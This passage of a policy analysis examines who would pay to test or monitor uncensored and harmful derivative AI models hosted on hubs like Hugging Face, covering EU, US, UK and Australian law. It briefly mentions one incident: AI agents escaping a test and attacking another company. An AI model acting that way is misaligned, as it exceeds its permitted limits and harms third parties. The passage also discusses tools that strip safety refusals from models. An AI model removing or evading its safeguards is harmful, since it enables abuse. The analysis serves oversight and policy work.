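Weidmann, the maker of Heretic, says most demand for models without refusals comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). He has an interest in saying so, and nobody has measured the share. However, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert who worries about the free distribution of these models, agrees that they help defenders investigate weaknesses.

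Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not justify the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make it possible to remove refusals, wants a compromise in which people can customize models without losing every safeguard.

A hub that removed all uncensored models would lose some users with lawful purposes. To remove only the worst ones, it would have to pay people to identify them. The hub avoids both problems by leaving most of the models up, unless someone makes it pay for the harm they cause.

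In May 2025, the model hub Civitai announced a ban on models of real people after pressure from the companies that process its payments. Civitai had revenue to lose, and the pressure worked without a lawsuit. But it also moved thousands of models to a competitor. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organized on the chat service Discord to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face.

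### What Nvidia's purchase might change

Nvidia expects to complete its $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face in 2027. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts Hugging Face's annualized revenue at about $150 million. Basic compliance testing would cost an estimated $345,000 a year, or about 0.2% of that revenue, so Hugging Face could afford it even without a new owner.

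When Huang announced the deal, he said Nvidia could help improve "platform reliability, safety, model evaluation, inference and deployment capabilities". He did not promise to test derivatives, and "model evaluation" could equally mean helping customers find the model that works best for them.

Nvidia would have more to lose than Hugging Face does now. A scandal over abuse images could embarrass a much larger company, and victims would have a richer defendant to sue. Nvidia also has the engineers and GPUs to test models at low cost.

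Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open-weight models, so it gains when more people use them. It has promised to keep the hub open to every model builder, and Stanciuc describes the hub's neutrality as a big reason for its popularity. Nvidia has published more than 500 of its own models there, so if it removed many derivatives of a competitor's models, people might suspect it of protecting its own. Published rules and an independent tester would reduce that suspicion, which gives Nvidia a possible reason to pay an outside monitor.

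### What existing laws make people buy

Laws on AI and software place costs on different parties. The table gives the likely effect of each on demand for the two services.

| Law | Whom it mainly binds | File scanning | Derivative monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers and a few modifiers | Little effect | Some demand from developers of the largest models |
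| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products | Creates buyers | No effect |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products, including software | Creates some buyers | No effect |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Large AI developers | Little effect | Little effect |
| SAFE AI Act (US draft) | AI developers | Little effect | Uncertain, probably small |

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, though many open-source releases carry lighter duties. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a model counts as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

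Hardly any derivative comes close to this limit. Suppose training the original took 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and an H100 GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A third of the original training would take one GPU about 231,000 hours and cost about $580,000 at $2.50 an hour. Casper and colleagues say that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and few hobbyists could have spent that much on one model. Heretic edits a model's weights without training it further. The people who make uncensored models therefore have almost no duties under this rule.

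The EU AI Act sets stricter rules for developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must assess and reduce serious risks, including risks from how people use their models, and report serious incidents. These duties apply even if the model is open-source.

A developer of such a model can hardly assess its risks without considering derivatives, so this is the general AI rule most likely to create a buyer for monitoring. But a developer may be able to comply by tampering with its own model before release and testing the result, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, which is simpler than tracking thousands of uploads. Some capable models also fall below the threshold. The 2024 DeepSeek-V3 technical report gives 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The usual rule of thumb is to multiply the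 product of these numbers by six, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The Commission can still designate a model that falls below it.

The Cyber Resilience Act, which will apply in full from December 2027, requires makers of software and connected devices to check that third-party components, including open-source ones, do not make their products insecure. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company that builds a downloaded model into its product will have another reason to scan the file.

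The Act exempts open-source software published outside any commercial activity, and hosting software on an open repository does not by itself count as selling it. Most of the cost therefore falls on product makers, who already had reason to fear malware. The law strengthens the existing market for malware scanning but places few obligations on hobbyist uploaders and hubs.

The new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the EU market from 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence, even if they never bought the product. The directive has a similar exemption for noncommercial open-source software, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

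The directive gives companies a reason to scan the models in their products and test how those products behave. It does little for people harmed by a modified model that someone else made. It covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, so it would not help a person who lost only money, such as $5,000 to a scam. Only individuals can claim, so a hospital cannot. The open-source exemption would not protect a business that sells access to an uncensored model, but the victim would still have to show that the model was defective even though it did what its user asked.

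**Large developers in the United States.** California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These thresholds exclude hobbyists and nearly all ordinary fraud.

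Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes a stronger source of demand. Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, so they will have to pay outsiders to examine their safety work. An auditor might ask an open-weight developer what happens when people modify its models, but the audit covers only the developer, and nobody has to examine the models that other people upload.

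The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If an AI agent escaped a test and attacked another company, as OpenAI's agents did in July, the developer might have to pay. An uncensored model that writes ransomware on request is a different case because its user intended the result. The bill would therefore probably create more demand for testing agents than for tracking derivative models, unless Congress extended liability to foreseeable misuse.

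### Laws that reach hubs

Hubs are an obvious place to impose a monitoring duty because there are few of them. For AI video models, *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) counts developers and distribution platforms in the tens, people who modify models in the thousands, and users in the millions.

The main US and EU rules for websites do not require them to monitor everything users post. Section 230, a US law from 1996, protects websites from most civil claims over material that other people post. Courts have not settled how far it protects a company that runs someone else's AI app on its own computers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to accept reports of illegal content, and a host can become liable if it learns of such content and does not act promptly. But the act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor.

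Australia's online safety standards include rules specifically for platforms that distribute AI models. In November 2025, the country's regulator, eSafety, announced that Hugging Face had tightened its terms after eSafety raised concerns. Users must now reduce the risk of their uploads generating child abuse or terrorist material. Hugging Face must enforce those terms when it learns of a breach, or risk a fine of up to A$49.5 million.

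The fine gives the company a reason to investigate reports but does not clearly require regular testing. eSafety's *Hugging Face* guide says people can see Protect AI's malware results before downloading a model. It also mentions reports of models that generate harmful material, but visitors have no comparable test result to check for that risk.

### When the model itself is illegal

Most laws on sexual abuse images punish people for making, sharing or possessing the images. The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 goes further by making it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool designed to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The definition of a tool includes electronic information as well as programs, so it can cover a LoRA that contains no executable code. The tool must have been made or adapted to generate such images, so the law does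 not cover every image model that could be misused.

Testing these models creates a legal problem because a successful test might produce an illegal image. The Act lets ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations to test whether models can generate such material. Ministers can also authorize tests for extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made without their consent.

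The provision removes an obstacle to testing but does not require anyone to pay for it, so it helps only those who already want to test. When the government proposed it in November 2025, the children's charity NSPCC argued that testing should be mandatory for developers. That requirement would create a buyer for testing.

Investigators may also be able to tell whether a model was trained on abuse images without producing any images. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes combining several kinds of evidence, including the model's weights and the early stages of its image generation. The framework still needs controlled experiments.

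The UK has passed a separate ban on distributing tools that make sexual images of adults without their consent, but Transformer reported in June that it was not yet in force. The European Parliament approved a related ban, also in June. Bouchaud and Semenzin say it covers AI systems designed to make such images and systems without reasonable safeguards against making them. It was due to apply from 2 December 2026, once the EU's member governments had formally adopted it.

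The requirement for reasonable safeguards could create demand for behavioral tests, because a developer needs to know whether its safeguards work. But the AI Act does not treat a set of weights as a complete AI system, so an app that undresses people falls more clearly under the ban than a LoRA file that someone else could put in an app. Stan (2026) similarly says in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that the tools do not have to be apps and are already on Hugging Face.

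The law on child abuse images offers some evidence that criminal penalties can attract funding. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, finds such images online and gives internet companies hashes that help them block copies. Most of its income comes from member companies, which have legal, reputational and moral reasons to keep the images off their services, even though the children in the images are not the customers. A shared list of illegal models could similarly help companies block exact copies, but compressed or altered versions would need new tests.

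### Objections to making someone pay

Anonymous uploaders are hard to sue and often have no money, so a victim who is awarded $1 million in court may recover nothing. Another account can also republish the model. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models are often modified in many stages across different countries, which makes it hard to decide who is responsible for the harm. These problems are a reason to regulate hubs or large developers, even when the uploader did more to cause the harm.

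A rule that applies to model hubs can also lead people to share models elsewhere. Alibaba runs a large hub in China, ModelScope, and people can share files directly without any hub. A country can fine a foreign company that does business there, but it has less power over one with no local customers or staff. The rule would still have some value if casual users did not look for another source, but nobody has measured how many would give up.

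The most widely supported objection is that liability or testing rules would discourage legitimate development. Anyone can now publish a derivative model for almost nothing, but a student who faced unlimited liability for a stranger's crime would be wise not to publish. Even a simple testing duty would be a burden. The earlier estimate of $80 per model assumes that one organization tests hundreds of models a month, so a student would have to learn the procedure or hire someone. Large companies could comply more easily and might end up with less competition.

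A rule could avoid much of this burden by exempting noncommercial uploaders and requiring large hubs to test the derivatives they host. The hubs could limit the tests to a few severe harms and let security researchers apply for access to restricted models. They would still have to pay for appeals and correct their mistakes. Smaller hubs outside the rule could also attract people with something to hide, as Hugging Face attracted Civitai's users in 2025.
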